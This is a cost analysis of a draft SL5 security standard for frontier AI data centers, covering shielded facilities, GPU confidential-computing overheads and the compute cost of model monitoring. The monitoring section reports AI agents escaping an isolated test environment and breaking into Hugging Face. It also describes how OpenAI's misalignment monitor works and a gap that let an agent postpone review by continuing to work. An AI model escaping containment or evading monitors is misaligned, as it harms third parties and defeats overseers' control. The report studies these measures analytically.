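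The Department of Defense's current price list, the *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026), is less useful for this purpose because its unit costs leave out most security equipment. They include conduits and trays for an intrusion alarm, but exclude the alarm itself, electronic security systems, cybersecurity and any protection against terrorism above the minimum.

The Army's factors also shouldn't be applied to the construction price of a data center, because they are meant for office prices and have to be combined with floor area. Epoch AI estimates that everything except computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt, and multiplying that by 2.7 would put the cost of security at $38 billion. But much of the $14 billion buys power and cooling equipment, which costs about the same whatever kind of wall surrounds it.

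### The Utah Data Center

The closest historical comparison is the data center that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, built on a National Guard post in Utah. The government awarded a $1.2 billion construction contract in September 2010, according to Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010). Army Technology and the public radio station WYSU (2013) put the site's power requirement at 65 megawatts, so the contract works out to $18.5 million per megawatt. Federal News Network's *Spy Center breaks ground to handle cyber data* (2011) gives a project cost of $1.5 billion, or $23 million per megawatt.

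*How much does it cost to build an AI data center?* (O'Neal, 2026) gives an older benchmark of $7 million to $12 million per megawatt for commercial data centers. O'Neal writes for a vendor and does not say which years the benchmark covers, so it is only a rough match for 2010. If it holds for that year, the Utah facility cost 1.5 to 3.3 times as much as a commercial site of the same power.

Much of that difference may have nothing to do with security. Army Technology lists 100,000 square feet of floor for servers, 900,000 square feet of technical support and office space, and 500,000 square feet of other facilities, such as a substation and fuel storage. Servers therefore took up only a fifteenth of the space. Nextgov reports the full 1.5 million square feet, while NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) gives one million, probably because it leaves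 out the other facilities. If the 900,000 square feet were all shielded offices, built at the $161 per square foot that the Army allowed for its headquarters example plus the 1.4 factor for extra construction, they would have cost about $350 million. The rest of the site would then have cost $13 million per megawatt, only 9 percent above the top of the commercial range.

That subtraction removes too much, since some of the support space must have held power and cooling equipment that any data center needs. But the $1.2 billion also leaves out some costs that a commercial budget might include, which pushes the estimate the other way, because the NSA bought the site's utilities infrastructure under a separate contract. The premium could be anywhere from about 10 percent to more than 200 percent, and part of it would be the cost of ordinary offices.

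The Utah facility may also have had little shielding. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 criteria, facilities on US military bases normally need only "red/black separation", which means keeping equipment that handles unencrypted secrets apart from everything else. If the same practice applied in 2010, the Utah price leaves out much of the cost of emissions protection, the item for which a historical price would be most useful.

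The exemption for bases might let AI developers meet the government's usual rules for classified work at a lower cost than the draft SL5 standard implies. An eavesdropper has to get fairly close to pick up stray signals, and a base keeps outsiders at a distance. The SL5 draft has no such exemption and calls for shielding around every Red Zone. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, private companies would finance, build and operate data centers on about 1,200 acres of Dugway Proving Ground, also in Utah.

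### From a building premium to a share of the bill

If the building makes up a tenth of the yearly bill, a 50 percent premium on it adds 5 percent to the bill. At the 18 percent share in the earlier breakdown, the premium adds 9 percent. That figure is a little high because the share includes land, taxes and substations, which SCIF rules barely affect.

The 50 percent premium is only an illustration. For comparison, Epoch AI adds 7 to 10 percent to construction costs for liquid cooling, which affects the plumbing of every server hall. The Army's prices offer a way to check whether security could cost several times as much as liquid cooling.

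This check assumes a Red Zone of 1.5 million square feet, the server floor a gigawatt would need at Utah's density. Modern AI racks use far more power per square foot, so the servers would need less space, but the Red Zone will probably also contain corridors, storage and some equipment rooms. At $1,360 per square foot, the shielded version would cost $2.0 billion, or 15 percent of the facility's $14 billion price. Annualized at Epoch AI's factor for buildings, that is $265 million a year, or 3 percent of the annual bill. The unshielded version would add about 2 percent. If the Red Zone covered 4 million square feet of buildings, the shielded version would cost $5.4 billion and add 8 percent.

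About $1 billion of the estimated $2.0 billion pays for monitoring the construction workers. This part of the estimate could easily be wrong, because a data center takes far more electrical and mechanical work per square foot than an office, so there would be more workers to monitor.

The estimate probably also leaves out some of the cost of filters. In a fully shielded room, every power line needs a filter and every cooling pipe needs special treatment where it enters, as In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains. An office SCIF has a few such openings and needs little power, but a gigawatt hall must bring in a gigawatt of power and remove the heat, so this cost depends more on power than on floor area. At an assumed $1 million per megawatt, it would add $1 billion to construction and 1.5 percent to the yearly bill.

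Secure offices for the staff are cheap by comparison. *Recipe* (Burke, Lindsey and Marquette, 2024), a training exercise on estimating the cost of classified facilities, uses 221 square feet per seat. At Area Development's top price of $1,000 per square foot, offices for 1,000 people would cost about $220 million and add 0.3 percent to the bill. Working in these offices may well cost a developer more than building them.

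### Shielding the hall or only the racks

NSA 94-106, the standard for the shielded racks, requires much more shielding than ICD 705. In Compliance Magazine describes the ICD 705 version as a layer of foil between two sheets of drywall, which builders then puncture with screws. NSA 94-106 calls for a metal enclosure closed on all six sides, with special doors and filters, that weakens signals by as much as 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz. Project documents often confuse the two standards, which the magazine warns can lead to large cost overruns.

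Thiergart and colleagues ask for the stronger standard only for racks in weight enclaves. At a site that mainly trains or runs protected models, that could be nearly every AI rack. The share would be much smaller at a site that mostly runs experiments on lesser models.

A gigawatt can power about 7,000 racks, assuming 140 kilowatts each. If a shielded enclosure for one rack costs $100,000, enclosing every rack would cost $0.7 billion. The $100,000 figure is a guess, but it is small next to the roughly $4 million of computing hardware per rack. Annualized at the same factor as the servers, the enclosures would cost $170 million a year, or 2 percent of the annual bill. Enclosing a tenth of the racks would add 0.2 percent.

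Shielding the hall to the weaker standard accounts for about $0.6 billion of the earlier estimate, or $80 million a year. On these assumptions, shielding only the racks that hold weights is cheaper than shielding the hall if they make up less than about half of the total. Above that share, shielding the hall is cheaper, partly because its shielding outlasts several generations of chips. The two approaches give different protection, and the draft calls for both.

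| Case | Extra cost per year | Share of an $8.5 billion yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% premium, building is 10% of the bill | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| 50% premium, building is 18% of the bill | $0.8 billion | 9% |
| Unshielded 1.5-million-square-foot Red Zone, a tenth of racks shielded | $0.2 billion | 2% |
| Shielded Red Zone of the same size, no shielded racks | $0.3 billion | 3% |
| Shielded Red Zone of the same size, all racks shielded | $0.4 billion | 5% |
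| Shielded 4-million-square-foot Red Zone, all racks shielded, extra power filters | $1.0 billion | 12% |

The draft's appendix, also online as *Open Questions*, leaves several of these choices undecided, including whether the racks need the full NSA 94-106 specification or a reduced one. If a reduced specification allowed modified commercial cabinets, the 2 percent for shielded racks could fall considerably.

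Another is the "TEMPEST zone" of the Red Zones, a classification that helps determine how much shielding a space needs. In government practice, a specialist reviews each project and chooses the most cost-effective measures, and the Department of Defense requires the accrediting official's approval for any that could be expensive. If the final SL5 standard adopted this case-by-case approach, a remote site with a wide perimeter might need no shielding around the hall.

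The largest cost uncertainty is whether weight enclaves need their own racks, rooms or buildings. Separate racks require little beyond the enclosures. Separate buildings may need their own power, cooling and fire suppression, and the appendix also doesn't specify how far Red Zones may share these systems. If the duplication raised the facility's $14 billion price by 10 percent, it would add about 2 percent to the yearly bill. Separate buildings would also make it harder to move chips between protected and ordinary work when demand changes.

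### Retrofitting an existing site

Converting an existing data center means paying for the same walls and shielding as in a new one, and also for emptying the building. Area Development expects that some existing SCIFs will have to be stripped to the bare shell to add radio shielding. In a data center, that means first removing the racks, power lines and cooling pipes.

Closing a data center to convert it could easily cost more in lost computing than the conversion work. Closing a one-gigawatt site for six months would waste about $4 billion of computing capacity, twice the estimated price of the shielded Red Zone. If that loss were spread over the building's remaining life, as construction costs are, it would add about 6 percent to the yearly bill. Converting one hall at a time would not help much, because each hall would still be closed during its own conversion. A developer could avoid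 most of the loss by converting each hall when its servers are due for replacement, but might have to wait several years.

Shielded racks are much easier to add later, since a developer can install them with the next generation of chips. Offices are also fairly easy to convert. The exercise by Burke and colleagues allows 18 months to convert a 110,000-square-foot building in downtown Minneapolis for highly classified programs. A developer that wants to keep SL5 as an option could therefore build the shell of its next data center to the standard and put off buying the racks and converting the offices until it needs them.

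### The cost of waiting for accreditation

A government SCIF cannot handle secret material until an official has accredited it. According to Area Development, accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months and could take 24 to 36 as the rules change. These figures are for defense contractors' facilities, and a first-of-its-kind AI data center might take longer.

The cost of a delay in approval depends on whether the chips are already installed. If they are, a year's delay wastes about $8 billion, which adds 12 percent to the yearly bill when spread over the building's life. An 18-month delay adds 18 percent. If the developer finishes the building first and orders the chips to arrive on the day of approval, only the $14 billion facility sits idle. At a 6.5 percent cost of capital, a year's delay then costs $0.9 billion, or about 1.4 percent of the yearly bill, though the developer would still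 be a year behind its competitors.

Much of the approval process can run alongside construction. The intelligence community's rules require an approved security plan before the construction contract is awarded, and the site's security manager inspects the work as it proceeds. The Department of Defense also recommends photographing walls before builders close them up, since nobody can check the insulation or foil afterwards. A developer could also use the chips for ordinary work until the site is approved. That would save most of the $8 billion but expose them to less secure networks and staff just before they take on protected work.

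The draft SL5 standard lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building, which avoids the government queue. Its appendix raises the question of whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. If it does not, SL5 developers will need government accreditation at a busy time. Fisher reports that a January 2025 memorandum requires all existing SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, and the private sector alone has more than ten thousand secure areas of various kinds. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so AI developers would compete with defense contractors for inspectors, specialist builders and vault doors.

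## How much computing speed do encryption and hardware protection take?

Security measures that slow the chips can easily cost more than a secure building. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, confidential computing typically adds 1 to 8 percent to the cost of running a model with well-tuned software, and 11 to 13 percent to the cost of training one. Those figures come from tests on a single server, but frontier developers train models across thousands of servers. Current chips also lack several protections in the draft SL5 standard, so benchmarks on them cannot measure what SL5 would cost.

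### Where the time goes

In an AI server, a general-purpose processor sends data and commands to several GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. Confidential computing runs the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the server's operating system cannot read, and extends that protection to the GPUs. Each GPU computes on unencrypted data at almost full speed. The delays occur when data moves between chips, because the hardware or software must encrypt it first.

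According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU cannot read the processor's protected memory, so the processor encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a "bounce buffer", a shared area outside that memory. The GPU copies the data from there, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much time such steps take by running each job with and without confidential computing on the same server with eight B200 GPUs. With encryption, data moved to each GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without it. The slowdown matters little for a model that stays in GPU memory, because even at 3.5 gigabytes per second, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 takes less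 than a minute.

Commands are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. Encryption raised the time to send one command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can require almost 200 commands. In a stripped-down test with 181 commands per token, each token took 2.4 times as long with encryption. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the commands in advance and submitted them all at once, encryption added only 4 percent to the time per token.

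Memory isolation has little direct effect on speed. It reserves 0.7 gigabytes of each B200's memory, or about 0.4 percent. Its indirect effect can be much larger. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the processor is still reading the previous one. With confidential computing, standard software waits for each copy between the two to finish, leaving the GPU idle.

Most checks that the GPU runs only approved code happen at startup. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, then proves its configuration cryptographically before it receives any secrets, which is called attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event that adds no delay to individual requests. Asad and Grunseid did not measure startup time, but even ten minutes of checks every day would take only 0.7 percent of the chips'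 time.

Models too large for one GPU also need to send data between GPUs, which NVIDIA's chips do over a fast connection called NVLink. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption reduced NVLink's raw capacity by 11 to 18 percent and increased the delay for small messages about fourfold. Their table shows a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second for the operation in which all GPUs combine their results. This is a 16 percent loss, although the table lists it as 10 percent.

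### Why batch size matters

A server usually processes requests in batches. A larger batch requires more calculation per step but roughly the same number of commands, so the fixed delay from encryption becomes a smaller share of the total time. In one test on a single B200 with eight requests in the batch, encryption added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, an increase of about 50 percent. Asad and Grunseid expect the increase to fall toward 15 percent at the batch sizes companies use in practice, even without better software. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on an H200, a chip from NVIDIA's earlier Hopper generation, running a model with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers).

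Traffic between GPUs doesn't shrink in the same way, because a larger batch also sends more data over the encrypted links. The slowdown depends on how long the GPUs wait for one another. They wait a lot during training, because they have to combine partial results or corrections to the model at every step, and the volume of data grows with the size of the model.

### Converting a slowdown into a cost

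The earlier example of a 10 percent slowdown that costs 11 percent follows a general rule. If protection reduces throughput by a fraction *t*, the same work takes 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) times as many chips, so the added cost is

overhead = 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) − 1 = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

A 3 percent loss of computing speed therefore raises the bill by 3.1 percent, and a 50 percent loss doubles it. The formula assumes that the replacement chips need their own share of buildings, power and networking. At a one-gigawatt site with a yearly bill of $8.5 billion, each percentage point of overhead adds $85 million.

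Training studies usually report extra time instead of lost throughput. A run that takes 13 percent longer uses 13 percent more chip time, so its overhead is 13 percent. Applying the formula to that figure would count part of the slowdown twice.

The table gives the main Blackwell results in both forms. The B300 is a later Blackwell chip. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them.

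| Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput loss | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 B200 | Running Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% | 52–64% |
| 1 B200 | Running Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, 1,024-token prompts, 256-token answers | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 B200s | Running MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s | The same | 2.8–3.6% | 2.9–3.7% |
| 8 B200s | The same model, 256-token answers | 14% | 17% |
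| B300s, number not stated | Running Qwen3.5-397B (NVIDIA's own figures) | 1.0–7.5% | 1.0–8.1% |
| 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model | 12% | 13% |
| 8 B200s | Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 10% | 11% |
| 8 B200s | Training the dense model with 8-bit numbers | 19% | 24% |

All rows except NVIDIA's come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai. That company appears to sell confidential computing, so both main sources have a commercial interest in low figures. But Asad and Grunseid publish many unflattering results and describe their set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

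### Running finished models

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that the overhead was below 7 percent for most typical language model queries and nearly zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the overhead came from data transfers between the CPU and the GPU.

On Blackwell, software makes the biggest difference. In the Qwen3-8B test, standard software kept the GPU 74 percent busy without confidential computing but only 57 percent busy with it. Copying finished tokens in a separate background task removed nearly all of this loss. This fix was not yet standard in the software Asad and Grunseid tested. A frontier developer could make such changes itself, so an estimate for SL5 should not include overheads above 50 percent, which are a sign of poor software.

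When a model is split across GPUs, longer answers also reduce the percentage loss in speed. The GPUs process many tokens together when reading a prompt, and exchange a lot of data. When writing the answer, they exchange little per step and spend most of their time reading from memory. In a series of single runs on eight GPUs, raising the answer length from 256 to 2,048 tokens cut the loss from 14 percent to about 1 percent. Repeated tests at the longer length gave a more reliable figure of about 3 percent.

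Developers can reduce the loss further by splitting the model differently. Tensor parallelism divides each layer among several GPUs, which must then combine their results at every layer. In a test with the attention layers split this way, the loss grew from 9 to 14.5 percent as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In another test, with a different model and no such split, it fell from 11 to 2 percent. The tests also used different numbers of GPUs, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Reorganizing software to reduce encrypted traffic might also slow it in other ways.

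NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance with these protections on, but only two of its 14 throughput tests reached that level. The average loss across all 14 was about 4 percent. With short prompts, the loss grew with batch size, from 2.0 percent at four simultaneous requests to 7.5 percent at 128. Encrypted traffic between GPUs probably explains some of the increase, because the model's weights take up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, more than one B300 can hold.

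A reasonable central estimate is therefore that encryption and hardware protection take 3 to 4 percent of computing speed at a secure site that runs models with well-tuned software, and more when answers are short. On Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, that loss comes to about $300 million a year, similar to the estimate for a shielded building.

### Training and what Blackwell changed

Hopper's standard eight-GPU mode encrypted data traveling between the processor and the GPUs, but it could not encrypt traffic between GPUs over NVLink. The mode was designed on the assumption that an attacker could not tap the connections inside the server.

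Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, estimated how much encrypting those connections would have slowed training. They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and learns from different examples. After each step, the GPUs average their corrections by passing pieces around a ring. With encryption, each GPU would have to decrypt every piece it receives and check it for tampering, then encrypt and sign what it sends on.

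With *n* GPUs, each averaging round requires 4 × (*n* − 1) rounds of encryption and authentication. GPT-2-XL, a small language model by current standards, needs 142 averaging rounds per training step, so four GPUs perform 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 rounds of encryption and authentication per step. Encryption and hardware protection made a training step on four GPUs take 8.7 times as long on average across six models, and almost 42 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Bundling the corrections into larger pieces reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to about 3 times. On eight GPUs, the average slowdown without bundling was 16 times.

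These figures come from emulation because NVIDIA had not released the necessary drivers, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs for the GPU. Their results closely matched the real system for language models on a single H100, but that check did not cover links between GPUs. The GPT-2-XL test was also close to a worst case, because memory limits allowed each GPU only one example per step, which left little calculation between exchanges. When the researchers divided the model's parameters between two GPUs instead of putting a full copy on each, encryption increased the total time by only 21 percent.

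Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the links have dedicated encryption hardware that works at close to full speed. Measured link capacity falls by 11 to 18 percent, which is more than "close to full speed" suggests but far less than the loss from encrypting in software.

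The 11 to 13 percent increase in training time on eight B200s is therefore a better basis for a cost estimate than the slowdowns from the Hopper emulation. Not all of the improvement is due to the chip, since the models and the methods of splitting the work also differed. The B200 figure also comes from only two ordinary training set-ups, both reported by the same two researchers.

Asad and Grunseid's third set-up, which used 8-bit numbers, took 24 percent longer. They attribute the training overhead entirely to encrypted communication, but reduced link capacity alone cannot explain this result. The largest measured loss of capacity was 18 percent, which would make even a job that only sent data take just 22 percent longer. Fixed delays per message or command probably contributed. The 8-bit version was slightly slower than the ordinary one even without encryption, so a developer would have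 little reason to use it.

Losing 11 to 13 percent of computing speed would cost a one-gigawatt site used only for training $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion a year. That is more than twice the $0.4 billion estimate for a shielded building with every rack shielded. If half of the site's work was training, with a 12 percent loss, and the other half was running models, with a 3 percent loss, the average loss would be 7.5 percent, or about $640 million a year.

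### The cost across many servers

Blackwell's results could be much worse when training spans more than one server. Normally, a network card can read directly from a GPU's memory. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential computing blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the second GPU. The processors also have to use the slow bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. Lee and colleagues also expect the processors to become the bottleneck.

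Suppose the normal network delivers 50 gigabytes per second to each GPU and the detour delivers 10. A training job that normally spends 5 percent of its time waiting for data from other servers would take 20 percent longer, and one that spends 10 percent waiting would take 40 percent longer. These figures are illustrative, and developers would reorganize the work to avoid some of the waiting. But frontier training depends so heavily on communication between servers that 13 percent may be closer to a lower bound than to a typical figure on current hardware.

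New hardware may remove the need for bounce buffers. An industry standard called TDISP lets a GPU or network card exchange encrypted data directly with protected memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster, but the processor and the GPU both have to support it. For traffic between servers, the network card must support it too.

Larger groups of linked GPUs would also help, because more traffic would stay on the fast connections. Epoch AI's model data center uses racks of 72 GPUs, while Blackwell's encrypted mode covers eight in NVIDIA's white paper. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across all 72 GPUs in its newer Vera Rubin racks at "near-unencrypted performance". This is a sales claim, and buyers would need tests on real training jobs before relying on it.

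### What current chips lack for SL5

Confidential computing was designed mainly to stop cloud companies from reading their customers' data. The draft SL5 standard calls for more protection because it assumes a state attacker who may have compromised the server's processor or obtained the chips themselves.

| Protection in the draft SL5 standard | NVIDIA Blackwell |
|---|---|
| The AI chip blocks outside access to its own memory | Depends on the host processor |
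| The AI chip runs only authorized, signed code | Signed firmware, but code verification depends on the host processor |
| Encrypted traffic between AI chips | Up to eight GPUs |
| Tamper protection for computing cores and memory | Basic physical attacks only |
| No leaks from combining individually approved operations | No mechanism |

The first gap matters because a state attacker who breaks the processor's protection could also undermine the GPU's. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to be a separate security zone that the processor cannot override. The chip would have to cut off the processor's access to the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data, and encrypt its results before restoring access. This could add a short wait to each transfer. The total delay would depend on how often the chip exchanges data with the processor, and existing benchmarks don't include it.

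Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial products exclude physical attacks. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, however, NVIDIA aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as devices that tap the connections to the processor, but not sophisticated ones. NVIDIA does not promise protection against an attacker who could open the chip or measure its memory directly. It also excludes attacks that only stop the system from working, whereas keeping the system available is a goal of the draft SL5 standard.

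The last gap in the table is that an attacker could leak data by running only approved operations in a particular order. The draft mentions two possible remedies. One is used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the host processor out of the trusted part of the system and has the chip check the order of tasks. The other is to combine many operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data. This might also recover some speed, because larger operations would mean fewer encrypted commands, but developers would have to rewrite and verify their software.

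SL5 hardware could be slower than today's confidential computing because of extra checks and tamper protection, or faster if direct encrypted transfers eliminate the worst delays. The 11 to 13 percent slowdown for training is best treated as the result of an incomplete version of the required protection.

The overhead also applies only in the weight enclaves, where the draft requires these features, so a site that does half of its computing there would have a total overhead of 6 percent instead of 12. The draft's cap on data leaving an enclave may add separate overhead to work that needs more than one enclave.

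The draft requires developers to encrypt the links even if the racks stand in a guarded, shielded hall. This makes sense against an attacker who may have recruited a technician or tampered with equipment before delivery. Developers might consider link encryption unnecessary because the hall already protects the links, and Hopper's unencrypted mode rested on a similar assumption. Omitting it could save a one-gigawatt training site up to about $1 billion a year. Whether link encryption is worth the money depends partly on how much the developer trusts its staff and suppliers.

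Waiting for chips with built-in security could cost more than the encryption itself. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers must design these features into a chip before production, which takes years. Suppose each new generation does 30 percent more work for the same money, and the secure version arrives one generation late. A developer limited to secure chips would then pay 30 percent more for new computing capacity, before counting any slowdown from encryption.

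### Dedicated hardware for protecting weights

Some experts want hardware built specifically to protect weights. The expert ranking in *AI Security Priorities* placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof "secure weight module" eighth. Such modules would resist theft and misuse of the weights, much like the device RAND proposed for running production models at SL5.

The module would have to contain the computing chips and their memory, or decrypt the weights inside a chip that is itself tamper-proof. Either option would be close to designing a new AI accelerator. A module that only stored the weights and sent them to ordinary GPUs as needed would be too slow. A GPU has to read weights from its memory for every token, and sending 400 gigabytes of weights over the current encrypted path, at 10 gigabytes per second, would take 40 seconds.

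Any price for tamper protection here is only illustrative. A one-gigawatt site has roughly 500,000 GPUs, based on the earlier estimate of 7,000 racks. If protection cost $1,000 per GPU, the site would pay $0.5 billion up front, or about $120 million a year, which is 1.4 percent of its bill. A $1 billion development program would add another $240 million a year if one such site paid for it alone over five years. If ten sites of the same size shared the cost, it would add less than 0.3 percent to each site's bill.

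Slower computing could cost more than the modules. If the protected chips were 5 percent slower, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $450 million a year, nearly four times the cost of the $1,000 modules. A tamper-proof enclosure could interfere with better cooling, faster memory and dense packaging, all of which make chips faster.

IAPS wants governments to fund research on hardening AI chips, for example through a program at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The developer may then not have to pay for the research, but it would still bear the cost of any speed its chips lost.

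## How much compute do monitoring, isolation and interruptions take?

Monitoring AI models as they work could take about as much computing as encrypting their data. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the work it covers. If that work makes up between 10 and 80 percent of a developer's computing, monitoring adds 2 to 16 percent to the developer's total. Isolating secure clusters would probably add several percent more by leaving chips idle, though nobody appears to have published an estimate. OpenAI also interrupted training several times in 2026, but in the one week with published figures, it used most of the affected computing capacity for other work.

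### What OpenAI's 20 percent covers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute needed for this monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored".

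At that point, OpenAI required models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. It required Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, to be monitored whenever the model used tools, whatever the purpose.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. Generating the attempts is inference, so the 20 percent applies only to that part of a training run, not to the weight updates. If generating attempts takes 60 percent of a run's compute, monitoring adds 12 percent to the run's compute. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, involves almost no inference to monitor.

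OpenAI also says that the cost varies substantially between workloads, possibly because some get more review than others. Detectors that use little compute scan the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to a second AI model, which reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer also flags the activity, an investigating agent examines it in more detail and can run code to check the evidence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the reviewer also gets a random 5 percent of the activity that the detectors did not flag. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the reviewer.

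Suppose reviewing a piece of work takes 15 percent as much compute as the work itself. If the detectors flag 5 percent of activity, about 10 percent goes to the reviewer in total, and reviews add 1.5 percent to the compute used. If all activity goes to the reviewer, reviews add 15 percent. The compute per review is assumed, but the example shows how the overhead could differ tenfold between two workloads under the same system.

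Better detection may also cost more. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two other GPT-5.6 models, although OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. If monitors have to improve along with the models they monitor, their cost will not fall just because older models get cheaper to run.

OpenAI has widened the coverage since August. It described the new system on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). According to Diario TI, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the system as covering most internal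 and external uses of the company's frontier models.

Diario TI's account of the October system gives no new percentage, so the August figure is still the best one to use. OpenAI probably spends more on monitoring in total now, because a similar percentage would apply to much more work. The average could also have changed, since the added workloads may cost more or less to monitor than the original ones.

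Closing gaps in monitoring coverage will take more compute. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, tested the version of the monitor that OpenAI used until July 21. They found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic it was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes for Codex and frontier reinforcement learning, which would mean more reviews of long tasks.

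### From monitored inference to all compute

Some news coverage described the 20 percent as a share of a larger total than OpenAI meant. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives the correct definition but then describes the compute required as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* says AI companies devote 20 percent of their resources to alignment problems, but the article explains that OpenAI did not mean 20 percent of its GPUs or its budget.

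Even a cluster that did nothing but monitored inference would not spend a fifth of its capacity on monitoring. For every 100 units of work, it would need 20 units for monitoring, which is a sixth of the 120 it uses in total. For a developer as a whole, the overhead is

overhead = 0.20 × *m*,

where *m* is monitored inference as a share of all compute before monitoring. The table applies this to a one-gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion a year.

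| Monitored inference as a share of compute | Overhead | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $0.2 billion |
| 40% | 8% | $0.7 billion |
| 80% | 16% | $1.4 billion |

OpenAI has not said which row is closest to its situation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the August announcement did not give the share of the company's total compute that it monitors. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

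The share is likely to grow as agents do more of the research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and one at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If monitoring added 20 percent, it would cost $120 a day for the median researcher's agents, or $30,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its customer prices, but usage on this scale would have been unusual at the start of the year. A share of 40 percent is therefore more plausible than 10 percent for a developer close to automating its research, which is the kind of developer the draft SL5 standard is meant for.

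### Whether monitoring belongs in the cost of SL5

SL5 is mainly meant to stop foreign states, whereas OpenAI's monitoring mainly guards against OpenAI's own models. The draft SL5 standard leaves that second threat to later versions. Its *Security Architecture Overview* mentions "autonomy threats" only as one of the concerns that a developer may consider, besides theft of weights and encryption keys, when deciding which building rules to follow.

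An estimate should therefore include monitoring only if it covers protection against both threats, rather than theft alone. The difference is 2 to 16 percent of compute, which is large enough to report the two totals separately.

Monitoring for foreign attackers overlaps with monitoring for misaligned models. OpenAI's monitors look for data theft and unauthorized access, and an agent under a foreign state's control might behave much like one acting on its own. Hostile material in training data could also make a model act against its developer. Nobody has published a way to divide the cost of monitoring between the two threats.

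A developer that already monitors its models for safety reasons would pay for that monitoring even without SL5, so the incremental cost of SL5 includes only the monitoring that the standard adds. Conventional security monitoring, such as watching doors, staff accounts and network traffic, is needed to prevent theft in any case, but it uses hardly any AI chips.

### Idle chips behind an air gap

Isolation wastes compute because separate clusters cannot share capacity. In an ordinary fleet, a developer can give idle chips to any team with work waiting. The draft standard requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs in a weight enclave, so moving a job in at short notice would be difficult.

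If the fraction of chip time spent on useful work falls from *U*₀ to *U*₁, the same work needs *U*₀ ÷ *U*₁ times as many chips. A drop from 90 to 85 percent adds about 6 percent to compute spending, and a drop from 90 to 80 percent adds 12.5 percent.

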